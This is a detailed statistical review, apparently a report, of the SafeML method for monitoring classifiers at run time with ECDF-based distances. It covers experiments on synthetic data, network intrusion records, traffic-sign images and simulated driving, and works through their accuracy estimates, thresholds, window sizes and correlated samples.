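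They used 80% of each dataset for ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. They kept 20% for validation. They tried five classifiers, including linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight line. For each classifier, they compared the accuracy estimated from each distance with the minimum true accuracy, the lowest value in the ten folds, because the worst case matters most for safety. The results for XOR were:

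| Classifier | Minimum true accuracy | KS | Kuiper | AD | Wasserstein | Wasserstein–AD mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.508 | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.903 | 0.755 | 0.986 |
| Decision tree | 0.987 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.993 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
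| Random forest | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.997 |

For the four good classifiers, the KS estimates were always below the minimum true accuracy, but within 0.07 of it. For linear discriminant analysis, whose minimum accuracy was close to 0.5, the KS estimate was too high by 0.26 and the mixture estimate by 0.48.

Overestimating a poor classifier's accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating a good one's. An underestimate causes a false alarm, whereas an overestimate lets the system keep acting on wrong answers without warning anyone. If an application required 90% accuracy, KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein would correctly reject linear discriminant analysis, but AD and the mixture would accept it. If it required 75%, all five would accept it. The authors had argued that their bound errs on the safe side, but all five ECDF-based estimates overestimated the accuracy of the one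 classifier that should have failed.

Aslansefat and colleagues conclude that AD, Wasserstein and the mixture gave the best estimates overall on XOR. This holds for the four good classifiers, where the mixture's average error was 0.012 and that of KS was 0.054. But guessing 99% every time would have given an average error of 0.009, at least as good as any of the distances, so these four of the five rows provide little evidence of whether the distances can distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. When the fifth classifier, linear discriminant analysis, is included, the mixture's average error rises to 0.105, slightly worse than the 0.096 of KS (own calculations).

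For Spiral and Circle, the paper reports the size of each error but not its direction. A straight line separates the classes poorly in both patterns, so the large errors for linear discriminant analysis are probably overestimates again. The averages for the other four classifiers were calculated for this report.

| Distance | Linear discriminant: XOR | Spiral | Circle | Average of the other four: XOR | Spiral | Circle |
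|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.264 | 0.099 | 0.329 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Kuiper | 0.262 | 0.088 | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
| AD | 0.394 | 0.270 | 0.412 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Wasserstein | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.347 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Wasserstein–AD mixture | 0.477 | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.080 |

The study names KS as the most effective distance overall. However, KS, Wasserstein and Kuiper have nearly equal average errors across all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier: 0.082, 0.082 and 0.083 (own calculations). It is clearer that AD and the mixture perform worst on the poor classifier, where performance matters most.

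### Why there was a distance without a shift

In all three experiments, the training and validation data came from the same distribution, so there was no shift to detect. The distances could come only from chance and from the classifier's mistakes, which make the predicted groups differ from the true classes. In the intrusion example above, before the attackers change their tools, the KS distance between the stored attacks and the predicted attacks is 0.023, which equals the detector's error rate, so one minus the distance equals its accuracy (own calculation).

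The paper does not explain how it converts a distance into an estimated accuracy, but one minus the average distance over the features fits the KS results for XOR well. If the points fill a square evenly, any straight boundary through the centre gives a true accuracy of 0.5 and an average KS distance of 0.25, so the estimate is 0.75, close to the reported 0.772. The boundary changes the distribution of each feature somewhat, but looking at the features separately cannot show that half of the points on each side belong to the wrong class (own derivation).

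All four reported estimates for the good classifiers are 0.93, which chance can explain (own inference). The reported minimum accuracies are fractions of 239 or 240, which implies about 240 points per fold and about 600 validation points, or 300 per class. Two random samples of 300 from the same distribution differ by an average KS distance of about 0.07, which would produce an estimate of 0.93 even for a perfect classifier.

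The same conversion makes less sense for the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the units of the features. If the estimate of 0.755 is one minus a distance of 0.245, then multiplying all coordinates by ten would change it to −1.45 (own calculation). The paper's statement that some distances need a coefficient before they can serve as estimates of accuracy may refer to this problem.

The study's results for the Bhattacharyya measure look odd, at about 0.50 for the four good classifiers and 0.15 for linear discriminant analysis. These values fit the Bhattacharyya bound itself, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two distributions are identical. The study may report the bound by mistake instead of an accuracy. If so, doubling the values puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, with about 0.99 for the good classifiers and 0.31 for the poor one (own inference). Bhattacharyya would then be the only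 one of the six measures to err on the cautious side for linear discriminant analysis.

### Network intrusions

For a more realistic test, Aslansefat and colleagues used CICIDS2017, a dataset of simulated network traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. It covers 40 hours over five days, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). The program CICFlowMeter turned the raw traffic into flows, which are records of single connections with about 80 features each. Monday has only normal traffic, and the other days include attacks. On Wednesday, four denial-of-service tools were run in turn to overload a server, each for between 13 and 23 minutes. Thursday morning had three attacks on web applications, ending with a two-minute SQL injection.

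The researchers trained four simple classifiers, including naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time using a random 70% of a day's data for training and testing and the other 30% to estimate accuracy. They plotted the distances against accuracy. For Wednesday's data, they judged Kuiper and Wasserstein best and the Chernoff measure worst. For Thursday's data, they preferred KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein, although the results varied more. The naive Bayes classifier had trouble recognizing the SQL injection.

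Random splits cannot show whether a monitor detects shift. Shuffling a day's flows and dividing them 70 to 30 gives two samples from the same distribution, which is how a permutation test simulates the absence of change. Repeating the split 100 times gives 100 cases without a shift. At most, the plots can show whether the distances follow the small differences in accuracy that arise by chance and from the classifier's mistakes. To test the monitor on shift, the researchers could have trained the classifier without one of the attacks and added it at test time, or trained on one day and tested on another.

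Random splits also make the classifiers look better than they are. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that flows from one user in CICIDS2017 are very similar and that the conversion to flows can divide one communication into several flows, so a random split puts closely related flows in both training and test data. With such a split, even a simple decision tree could identify the malicious flows perfectly. The study instead split the data by attacker and type of attack, which is closer to real operating conditions.

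*Network Intrusion Datasets* reports that the data contain duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems. Lanvin and colleagues, cited in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), found that such errors substantially change the reported performance of detectors. The 2026 paper uses a corrected release by Engelen and colleagues. SafeML's 2020 results predate these corrections, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the corrected data.

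Average accuracy is also a weak measure of a detector's performance. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports 1,432,904 normal flows after cleaning, about 84% of the flows in the five categories it uses, and only 6,933 flows from brute-force attacks. A detector that missed all of these attacks would lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy (own calculations). A monitor that estimated accuracy to within one percentage point could therefore overlook that the detector was missing one kind of attack entirely.

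### The sliding window and the numbered classes

Aslansefat and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to run-time monitoring. They took 1,500 flows of Wednesday's first class as the reference set and moved a window of 1,500 flows through the day. The average distance rose and fell as the traffic changed from one class to another. It changed only slightly for class five and hardly at all for class six, which had very few flows. They suggest a smaller window for class six.

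Simple arithmetic supports their explanation. With 1,500 values in each sample, the 5% critical value of KS is about 0.05, so a class must contribute roughly 75 flows to the window to produce a gap that large by itself (own calculation). The test would miss an attack that needs only a handful of connections. A smaller window would help, but it would reduce the test's power to detect subtle changes in the rest of the traffic.

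The experiment shows that several of the attacks produce flows with different distributions from the reference traffic. But the comparison can be made without a classifier, so it cannot show that the distance rises when a classifier starts to make mistakes. An attack would change the distance by the same amount whether or not the classifier recognized it.

The study then computed Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, between the distances and the class labels. The correlations were strongest for Wasserstein and the mixture. But the labels are names written as numbers, so a different numbering gives a different correlation. If four classes have average distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1. If they are numbered 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead, it is 0 (own calculation). A fairer analysis would measure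 how much of the variation in distance lies between the classes, which does not depend on how they are numbered.

The first SafeML study reports p-values of zero for these correlations and presents them as confirmed. With enough windows, even a trivial correlation produces a p-value that small, and it does not make the numbering meaningful. Neighbouring windows also share most of their flows, so they are far from independent, and an ordinary p-value, which assumes independence, exaggerates the evidence.

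Later SafeML papers overstate these findings. Farhad and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the first study showed a negative correlation between distance and accuracy, and Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues wrote the same in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023). The 2020 paper announces a discussion of this correlation, but the section in question gives correlations with class labels instead. It plots distance against accuracy only for the random splits and gives no correlation coefficient for those plots.

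### Limitations the authors state

Aslansefat and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give two limitations. The first is that they examined only classification, though they expected the method to work for other tasks. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* notes that others have since extended it to time series and regression.

They also acknowledge that some classifiers tolerate certain shifts, so a large distance does not always mean lower accuracy. They suggest that the distance could then serve as evidence of the classifier's robustness. But engineers can claim robustness only if they know that accuracy stayed high despite the shift, and they need labels to measure accuracy.

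In the 2020 procedure, a low distance is enough to trust the classifier. The SafeML project now cautions in its *Frequently asked questions* that a small distance does not by itself establish that a classifier is correct, robust or safe. It advises users to choose a threshold by measuring false alarms and missed shifts on representative data. The 2020 study measured neither because it never set a threshold. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

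## Traffic signs: comparing images pixel by pixel

The 2020 study used synthetic points and network records, whose features are already columns of numbers. Photographs have no such columns, so Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, treated every pixel as a feature. They called this version SafeML II and tested it on images of German traffic signs, with a neural network as the classifier.

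### From a photograph to 2,700 distances

The program splits each 30 × 30 pixel photograph into red, green and blue channels and writes each channel as a row of 900 numbers, which gives 2,700 features. The engineers store one ECDF per feature for each of the 43 kinds of sign, or 116,100 ECDFs in total (own calculation).

In operation, the monitor groups and compares inputs as in 2020, using a window of 15 images. But before applying a threshold, SafeML II runs a bootstrap of 1,000 iterations for each distance and discards the distance if its p-value is 0.05 or more. This requires about 2.7 million distance calculations for one window of one kind of sign (own calculation).

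SafeML II also adds a check before deployment, in which engineers reject a classifier if its accuracy is below a limit, such as 95%. This would have excluded the linear classifier whose accuracy the 2020 distances badly overestimated. The check does not help when a good classifier becomes inaccurate on the road, which is the problem a run-time monitor is meant to detect.

Aslansefat and colleagues reverse the threshold rule in one sentence of the paper, where they write that the system trusts the classifier if the distance is *higher* than the threshold. They state the rule correctly in their description of the procedure, where trust depends on high confidence.

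### Fifteen misread speed-limit signs

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), built for a competition in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues extracted 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign from about ten hours of daytime video, as described in *Man vs. Computer*. Each physical sign appears in 30 images, taken as the car drove towards it. People classified 98.84% of the test images correctly on average, and the best competition entry, a committee of neural networks, reached 99.46%. The network in the SafeML II study reached 97.97%.

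Aslansefat and colleagues looked more closely at the 60 km/h sign, which has 1,410 training images and 450 test images. The network classified 435 of the test images correctly and mistook the other 15 for different signs, an accuracy of 96.7% (the paper gives 0.9655). The researchers compared these 15 images with the training data and mapped the Wasserstein distance at each pixel.

The largest distances were in the middle of the image, in all three colours. The maps also showed differences in the background around the sign, but these disappeared when the p-value filter was applied. This is plausible because trees, walls and sky vary so much in the training images that 15 more backgrounds rarely stand out (own inference). The paper adds that a careful person could probably still read the misclassified sign shown as an example, and cites this as support for asking the driver.

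### Why this is not a test of detection

The researchers needed the correct labels to find the 15 errors. Nobody has those labels in operation, so a window can't be built from only the wrong predictions.

A real window can mix right and wrong predictions. If the network misreads one 60 km/h sign in 30 and the errors are independent, a window of 15 such images contains no error 60% of the time and exactly one error 31% of the time. The chance of 15 errors is less than 1 in 10²². One misread image can move the window's ECDF by at most 0.067, but the KS distance must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level (own calculations). The experiment therefore tested only a window of 15 errors, which a car would almost never collect under these assumptions.

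Errors are not really independent, since a camera takes many pictures of the same sign. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the winning committee's errors to a single sign, which was overexposed in about half of its images. One faded sign could therefore fill a window with errors. But 15 images of one sign in perfect condition would also differ from the training data, which mix 47 physical signs (own calculation from 30 images per sign). A monitor could easily raise an alarm in both cases.

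The paper has no distance map for a window of 15 correctly classified images of the same kind of sign. Without this control, we can't tell whether the distances come from whatever made the network fail or from ordinary differences between a few images and many. The 450 test images show only 15 physical signs, so the 15 errors may come from just one or two of them (own calculation).

The grouping may have relied on the labels too. Aslansefat and colleagues say the maps compare wrong predictions with the ground truth, which suggests that they used training images of the 60 km/h sign. Farhad and colleagues say the comparison images were selected at random from the training set. A run-time monitor would instead have to use training images of the sign that the network predicted.

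*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) fixed the grouping but kept the selection. The study simulates a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader, and again uses GTSRB. It compares a single image with the training images of the *predicted* sign, using one Wasserstein distance per colour channel, and flags the image if the p-value is 0.01 or less in any channel. The two misclassified images analysed in detail both had p-values of 0.0000 in all three channels.

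Such p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. One photograph has one lighting condition, while the training images mix many. The hundreds of pixel values in a photograph are also far from independent, so a test that assumes independence can reject a good image (own reasoning). In another table of ten cases from the study, the monitor flagged all six signs that the network misread, but also two of the four it read correctly.

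The study feeds these flags into a Bayesian network, a model that combines evidence into probabilities. A flag typically raises the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%, and the vehicle then falls back to a simpler form of cruise control, which the authors call non-disruptive. Ten selected cases can't establish a false-alarm rate. But if a monitor did flag every wrong prediction and half of the correct ones, and the classifier was right 98% of the time, only about one alarm in 25 would correspond to an actual error (own calculation).

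### What 2,700 tests find by chance

Even when nothing has changed, the p-value filter keeps about 135 of the 2,700 distances by chance, and possibly far more if the window holds 15 consecutive images of one sign. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, these chance differences appear on a map as patches, which are easy to mistake for damaged parts of the sign.

A Bonferroni correction would control these false positives, but with a window of 15 the test would have very little power. At the corrected limit of 0.0000185, the constant in the KS formula is c = √(−ln(0.0000185 / 2) / 2) = 2.41, instead of the usual 1.36. With a very large reference set, the critical value is 2.41 / √15 = 0.62 (own calculation). This is only approximate because the formula is meant for large samples.

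A gap of 0.62 is very large. It occurs, for example, if all 15 images are darker at that pixel than 62% of the training images. It isn't enough for all 15 to be darker than the training median, because that would happen by chance in one window out of 32,768, more often than the corrected limit allows (own calculation). A covered lens would probably trigger such a monitor, but light fog might not.

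The paper also doesn't explain how to combine the distances that pass the filter into one number. For a window of 15 images without any shift, the average KS distance over all pixels is about 0.2. Averaging only the distances that pass the filter gives about 0.4, because the filter keeps the largest ones. Counting the discarded distances as zero gives about 0.02 (own calculations). An engineer who copies a threshold needs to know which of these averages it applies to.

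### Estimating accuracy for five signs

As in 2020, the researchers turned the distances into estimates of accuracy. They did this for five kinds of sign they considered safety-critical, and compared the results with those of the uncertainty wrapper, a method Kläs and Sembach proposed in 2019. The wrapper attaches an uncertainty estimate to each output of a model. The estimate takes into account how well the model fits, how good the input data are, and whether the model is operating within its intended scope.

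The comparison used only the lower end of a Wilson interval, which is a range of plausible values for a success rate:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the accuracy on n labelled images, and z sets the confidence level. The study used z = 3.29, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence, not the 99.99% the paper gives. For the 60 km/h sign, with 435 of 450 images correct, the lower bound is 0.926 (own calculation).

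The Wasserstein estimate was closest to the true accuracy for three of the five signs. Anderson–Darling was closer for the crossroads warning, and the Wilson bound for the yield sign. This is weak evidence that Wasserstein is the better method, because if six independent methods were equally good, one of them would still come first for at least three of five signs about 21% of the time (own calculation).

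It is also unfair to judge the Wilson bound by how close it is to the true accuracy, because the bound is meant to be lower. For the 60 km/h sign, the bound is about four percentage points below the observed accuracy. An engineer who wants a cautious figure would prefer that to an estimate that is closer on average but sometimes too high.

The Wilson bound's main weakness is that it is calculated from labelled images collected in advance, so it stays the same when fog comes down. A distance might do better in fog. This comparison could not test that, because the benchmark's designers had divided their recordings at random into training and test signs, with no deliberate shift between them.

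Aslansefat and colleagues also compared the Wasserstein estimates with and without the p-value filter. The estimates followed the changes in true accuracy only with the filter. They conclude that filtered distances are generally more reliable and less noisy. This makes sense for windows of 15, where chance alone produces large distances, but the evidence is a single chart without a correlation coefficient. They also chose Wasserstein for this chart because it had performed best on the same benchmark. SafeML's current *Python quick start* is more cautious and warns that a distance is not a calibrated probability of failure.

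### Why the images have to line up

Comparing pixels makes sense only if the same position shows the same part of the sign in every image, which is often not the case in this benchmark. According to GTSRB's *Dataset* page, the original images range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, some are not square, and the sign is not always in the centre.

The borders around the signs also cause problems. Each border is 10% of the sign's size, but at least 5 pixels, so a distant sign 15 pixels wide sits in an image about 25 pixels wide, and a near sign 100 pixels wide sits in one about 120 pixels wide. Unless the borders are cropped first, scaling both images to 30 × 30 pixels makes the first sign 18 pixels wide and the second 25 (own calculation). The red ring of a speed-limit sign then begins about 6 pixels from the edge of the first image and 2 or 3 pixels from the edge of the second. A window of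 distant signs can therefore differ from the training data all along the ring, even when the network classifies every sign correctly.

Networks tolerate such displacements better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. Many, including the one in this study, contain max-pooling layers. These layers divide their input into small blocks, here 2 × 2, and pass on only the largest value in each. If an edge moves by one pixel but stays within its block, the output is the same. Stallkamp and colleagues note that pooling makes networks more robust to small shifts in position, but they attribute two of the winning committee's errors to signs that were off-centre because of inaccurate annotation.

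Aslansefat and colleagues therefore proposed comparing values from a middle layer of the network instead of raw pixels in a later version. Farhad and colleagues did something similar in 2022 with features from the last layer. Such a monitor should react less to harmless displacements. However, it works only with classifiers whose internals are accessible, and engineers have to compute new ECDFs whenever they retrain the network. It also misses the error when an unfamiliar sign produces the same internal values as a 60 km/h sign, because the distance is then zero even though the prediction is wrong (own reasoning).

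Testing internal features instead of pixels eases the multiple-testing problem much less than a larger window would. The layer just before the output in the 2021 network has 256 values, about a tenth of the number of pixel values. With a window of 15 and a Bonferroni correction, this lowers the critical KS value only from 0.62 to 0.55 (own calculation).

### A follow-up with objects on the road

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist asked whether SafeML could warn a car when conditions in the field have changed. Their example is a system trained on city traffic that then drives in the countryside, where it has to recognise animals and fallen trees. They used nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated street scenes, and cut out the labelled objects, which fall into 23 classes such as pedestrians, vehicles and barriers.

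They trained a network on these cut-outs, then computed the five ECDF-based distances between training and test images for each class. The network's average accuracy on the test images was 91.1%. Barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and the largest distance. The authors conclude that distance and accuracy are correlated and that the approach works for complex driving data.

However, the field conditions in this experiment did not change. The official test images had no annotations, so the researchers randomly split the validation images and used one half as their test set. The two halves therefore did not differ systematically in location, season or camera. The correlation is between classes, so it does not show that the distance for a given class grows when the network starts to fail on it. The researchers attribute the result for barriers to the many types of barrier in that class, not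 to shift. A varied class is harder to classify, and it may also produce larger distances between two samples. Knowing this can help during development, and the researchers suggest dividing the class.

The barriers also strongly influence the correlation. This class accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy among the 23 classes. If it also accounted for half of the variation in distance, the correlation would be around −0.5 even if the other classes showed no relation (own calculations). Bergler and colleagues show the relation in charts but report no correlation coefficients, with or without the barriers.

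Their program was too slow for real-time use, even on a computer with two processors and two graphics cards. This was partly because they kept every cut-out at its original size, so the network had to process the cut-outs one at a time. They also set no threshold and left finding a suitable one to future work.

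## Choosing window size and threshold in simulated driving

The SafeML studies of 2020 and 2021 left open how many inputs a window should hold and how large a distance should raise an alarm. In 2022, Farhad and colleagues proposed a way to choose both. They tried it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and on the German traffic sign dataset.

### The procedure

The window size comes from a power analysis, which works backwards from the result the engineers want. They state how large a difference the test should detect and with what probability, and the analysis gives the number of samples they need. Farhad and colleagues measure the difference between the training and test sets with Cohen's d:

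d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

An ordinary comparison of two means, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, needs about 15.7 / d² values in each group, where d is the difference between the means in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 values per group, and detecting a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,570 (own calculations).

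The threshold comes from the classifier's mistakes on labelled data:

1. The engineers split their data into a training set and a test set, and draw a uniform random sample of the training set to serve as the reference set. A sample is quicker to compare in operation than the full set.
2. They train the classifier, run it on the test set, and separate the wrong predictions from the right ones.
3. They compute the distance between the wrongly classified inputs and the reference set. This distance is the first threshold.
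4. They raise the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviation until the rates of correct and false alarms suit the application.

The average distance of failing data is a high starting point for a threshold. If the distances of failing windows are spread evenly around that average, half of them fall below it, so the monitor initially misses half of the failures. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a threshold one standard deviation above the average misses 84% (own calculations). Engineers could instead use windows on which the classifier does well, set the threshold so that only 5% of these raise an alarm, and then measure how many failures the monitor detects.

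### Three kinds of driver

In CARLA, Farhad and colleagues ran an autopilot with three driver profiles. The safe driver stays 30% below the speed limit, obeys every sign and keeps 5 metres from other cars. The moderate driver drives at the limit, ignores half the signs and keeps 3 metres. The dangerous driver exceeds the limit by 30%, ignores all signs and keeps no distance. The researchers say they designed the profiles only to supply plausible labels, not to model risk accurately.

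The classifiers in this experiment predict the car's speed level (slow, moderate or fast) from its three location coordinates, not from camera images. The researchers tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. They used the nearest-neighbour classifier for the main results because it was simple and performed well.

They ran the power analysis for each profile, and the largest sample size it returned was 91 frames. Multiplying this by a safety factor of 1.3 gives 118, and they used a window of 120 frames, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

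They then computed the distances from the reference set to the correctly and incorrectly classified parts of the test set. The table shows the means for two of the four distances.

| Classifier | KS, correct | KS, incorrect | AD, correct | AD, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 | 8.6 | 35.4 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 | 18.6 | 56.7 |
| LSTM | 0.058 | 0.177 | 13.6 | 43.2 |

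The incorrect predictions lie three to four times as far from the reference set as the correct ones. Farhad and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that inputs unlike the training data make the classifier less accurate.

However, the same pattern appears without any shift. The researchers split one dataset into training and test data, so the two have roughly the same distribution F. Suppose 5% of the predictions are wrong, and let C and W be the distributions of the correctly and wrongly classified inputs. Then F = 0.95 · C + 0.05 · W, and subtracting gives

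C − F = 0.05 · (C − W)

W − F = 0.95 · (W − C)

The KS distance from the whole is therefore 19 times as large for the wrong predictions as for the correct ones (own derivation). When a dataset is split into two parts that differ, the smaller part is always further from the whole. The wrong and correct predictions would differ if, for example, most errors happened near junctions. The measured ratio is well below 19, presumably because random variation adds to both distances.

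The two groups also differed in size, which affects the distances, so the researchers drew random samples of various sizes from each group. The wrong predictions still had the larger distance at every size. The derivation above predicts this result too, because it concerns the distributions and not the number of samples.

They also found that the distances grew with sample size, and suggest that larger samples make the distributions easier to distinguish. CvM and AD are expected to grow because they are sums over all values. For KS and Wasserstein, the average distance between a random sample and a fixed reference set cannot grow as the sample gets larger (own derivation).

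For the main CARLA map, Town 1, Farhad and colleagues report first thresholds of 0.087 for KS and 388 for CvM. The KS threshold is close to the 0.083 in the table, but the CvM threshold is far lower than the mean distances in the whole test set, which were 5,743 for wrong predictions and 1,570, four times the threshold, for correct ones. This is probably because the researchers computed the thresholds on much smaller samples (own inference).

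### How often the monitor raised an alarm

To measure alarm rates, the researchers counted a 120-frame window as failing if the classifier got every frame wrong, and as acceptable if it got 96 frames right, an accuracy of 0.8. A false alarm is therefore an alarm on a window with that accuracy. The researchers plotted the rates of correct and false alarms for each distance measure as the threshold rose, but gave no numbers in the text.

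For the moderate driver, they found a suitable threshold for CvM, AD and Wasserstein, but not for KS. Their explanation is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that KS raised false alarms about as often as correct ones. For the dangerous driver, the curves had similar shapes, but the ratio of correct to false alarms was much worse for all the distances. The results were similar in two other simulated towns, Town 2 and Town 4. The paper has no such curves for the safe driver.

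The dangerous driver may be hard to detect because the classifier predicts speed from location. A faster driver on the same streets visits the same places, but the correct label at each place changes from "moderate" to "fast". This is close to a pure concept shift, which an input monitor cannot detect. The distribution of locations changes only slightly, for example because a driver who ignores signs spends fewer frames waiting at junctions (own inference).

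The problem with KS may come from the windows. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in four seconds. If the reference positions are spread evenly over a town 400 metres wide, the window covers at most 14% of them, so the KS distance for that coordinate is at least 0.43. On a street at right angles to that coordinate, the distance is at least 0.5 (own calculations). Both values are far above the first threshold of 0.087, so the window would exceed it whether or not the classifier is right. If the threshold rises by 0.1 standard deviation, or 0.002, per step, it would take more than 170 steps to reach 0.43. The Wasserstein distance still distinguishes between such windows because it grows with their distance from the rest of the data, whereas KS cannot exceed 1.

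### No windows between 0 and 0.8

The choice of windows made the monitor's task much easier than it would be on the road. The experiment included no windows with an accuracy between 0 and 0.8, but a window with an accuracy of 0.7 is a failure if the application requires 0.8. Farhad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an extreme case and explain that it minimizes false alarms.

A mixture calculation gives an idea of how much easier it is to detect an extreme drop in accuracy, from 0.8 to 0, than a drop from 0.8 to 0.7. If a share e of the frames in a window is wrong, the window's distribution is (1 − e) · C + e · W, where C and W are the distributions of correct and wrong frames. The gap between two windows is proportional to the difference in their error shares, which is 0.8 for the first drop and 0.1 for the second. A gap one-eighth as large takes about 64 times as many samples to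 detect with the same power, so the window would need 7,680 frames instead of 120, or more than four minutes of driving, even if all frames were independent (own calculations).

Windows with an accuracy of 0 are also strange. The classifier's accuracy on the test set was around 0.9 or better, and at that accuracy the chance of 120 independent errors in a row is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ (own calculation). Either the errors came in long runs because the car stayed in places where the classifier was wrong, or the researchers put the windows together from misclassified frames. In the first case, the frames are far from independent, which undermines the power analysis. In the second, a car would not collect such windows.

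### What the power analysis leaves out

The usefulness of a power analysis depends on the difference engineers choose to detect, which should be the smallest shift that would make the classifier unacceptable. Farhad and colleagues instead use the difference between the training and test sets, which has no fixed relation to harm. If engineers create these sets by splitting one dataset at random, the true difference is zero and no number of samples is enough. Detecting a chance difference of d = 0.02 would require about 39,000 samples in each group (own calculation).

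Cohen's d also measures only a difference in means, while SafeML is meant to detect any change in the distribution. If the training positions are spread evenly over 400 metres and the car stays within 20 metres of the centre in operation, the mean position is the same and d is zero, but the KS distance is 0.45 (own calculation). d is also zero when a sensor becomes noisier but its average reading stays the same.

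A sample size calculated for comparing means is too small for a KS test, even when only the mean changes. The paper does not state its power and false-alarm rate, but with the usual 80% and 5%, 91 samples correspond to a difference in means of about 0.42 standard deviations. Between two normal distributions, that shift produces a true KS distance of 0.17, whereas the 5% critical value for two samples of 91 is 0.20 (own calculations). The measured distance would therefore exceed the critical value less than 80% of the time. A more direct way to choose the sample size is to simulate the distance that the monitor will use. The group's later bootstrap power analysis gave 140 samples.

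The size of the reference set also affects the threshold. With a window of 120 and a very large reference set, the 5% critical value of KS is 0.124. If the reference set also has only 120 values, the critical value rises to 0.175 (own calculations). Using only a sample of the reference set to save computing time can therefore reduce the monitor's power. Some recent monitors nevertheless use small reference sets. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which studies classifiers that detect unsafe text, uses windows of 100 or 200 scores and a reference set of the same size, which stays fixed once monitoring begins.

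### The distance a window has by chance

The mean KS distances of 0.019 and 0.083 suggest a threshold somewhere between them, but these figures come from the whole test set. A window of 120 has a much larger distance by chance. If its values are independent draws from the training distribution itself, and the reference set is very large, the average KS distance is about

0.87 / √120 ≈ 0.08

This is four times the mean distance of the correct predictions and almost equal to the mean for the incorrect ones (own calculations). The next table shows how often a monitor that uses one feature and such windows would raise an alarm when nothing has changed (own calculations).

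| KS threshold | Where it comes from | False alarms on unchanged data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | Halfway between 0.019 and 0.083 | About 90% |
| 0.087 | First threshold for Town 1 | About 31% |
| 0.124 | 5% critical value | 5% |

The standard deviation for the KS threshold was 0.02, so the first threshold is about 18 steps of that size from the 5% critical value. With the threshold set at the critical value, the monitor would miss many windows whose true distance from the reference set is 0.083. A distance of 0.083 would need about 270 independent values to be significant at the 5% level (own calculation).

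Even at the 5% rate, a monitor that completes a window every four seconds would produce about 45 false alarms per hour (own calculation), so continuous monitoring needs a rule that limits false alarms over many windows.

### Consecutive frames are not independent samples

The calculations so far assume 120 independent values, but frames recorded one-thirtieth of a second apart are far from independent. At 50 km/h, the car moves less than half a metre between frames, so each location is almost the same as the one before.

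Statisticians describe this with the lag-one correlation ρ, the correlation between each value and the next. From it they estimate an effective sample size, the number of independent values that would give an equally precise mean. If the correlation falls by the same factor with each further frame, the effective size of n values is roughly

n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, 120 frames carry about as much information on the mean as six independent ones (own calculation). *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a study of fluid simulations, gives a more general formula that also suits short series:

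N_eff = N / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/N) · ρₖ), summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Here ρₖ is the correlation between values k frames apart. For a window of 120 frames, this formula gives the following results (own calculations).

| Lag-one correlation | Effective number of independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 |

For a car's position within a town, a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive frames is more realistic than 0.9. At 0.99, four seconds of driving give little more information about the car's position than a single frame. Even at 0.9, it would take about 1,730 frames, or almost a minute of driving, to match 91 independent frames (own calculation).

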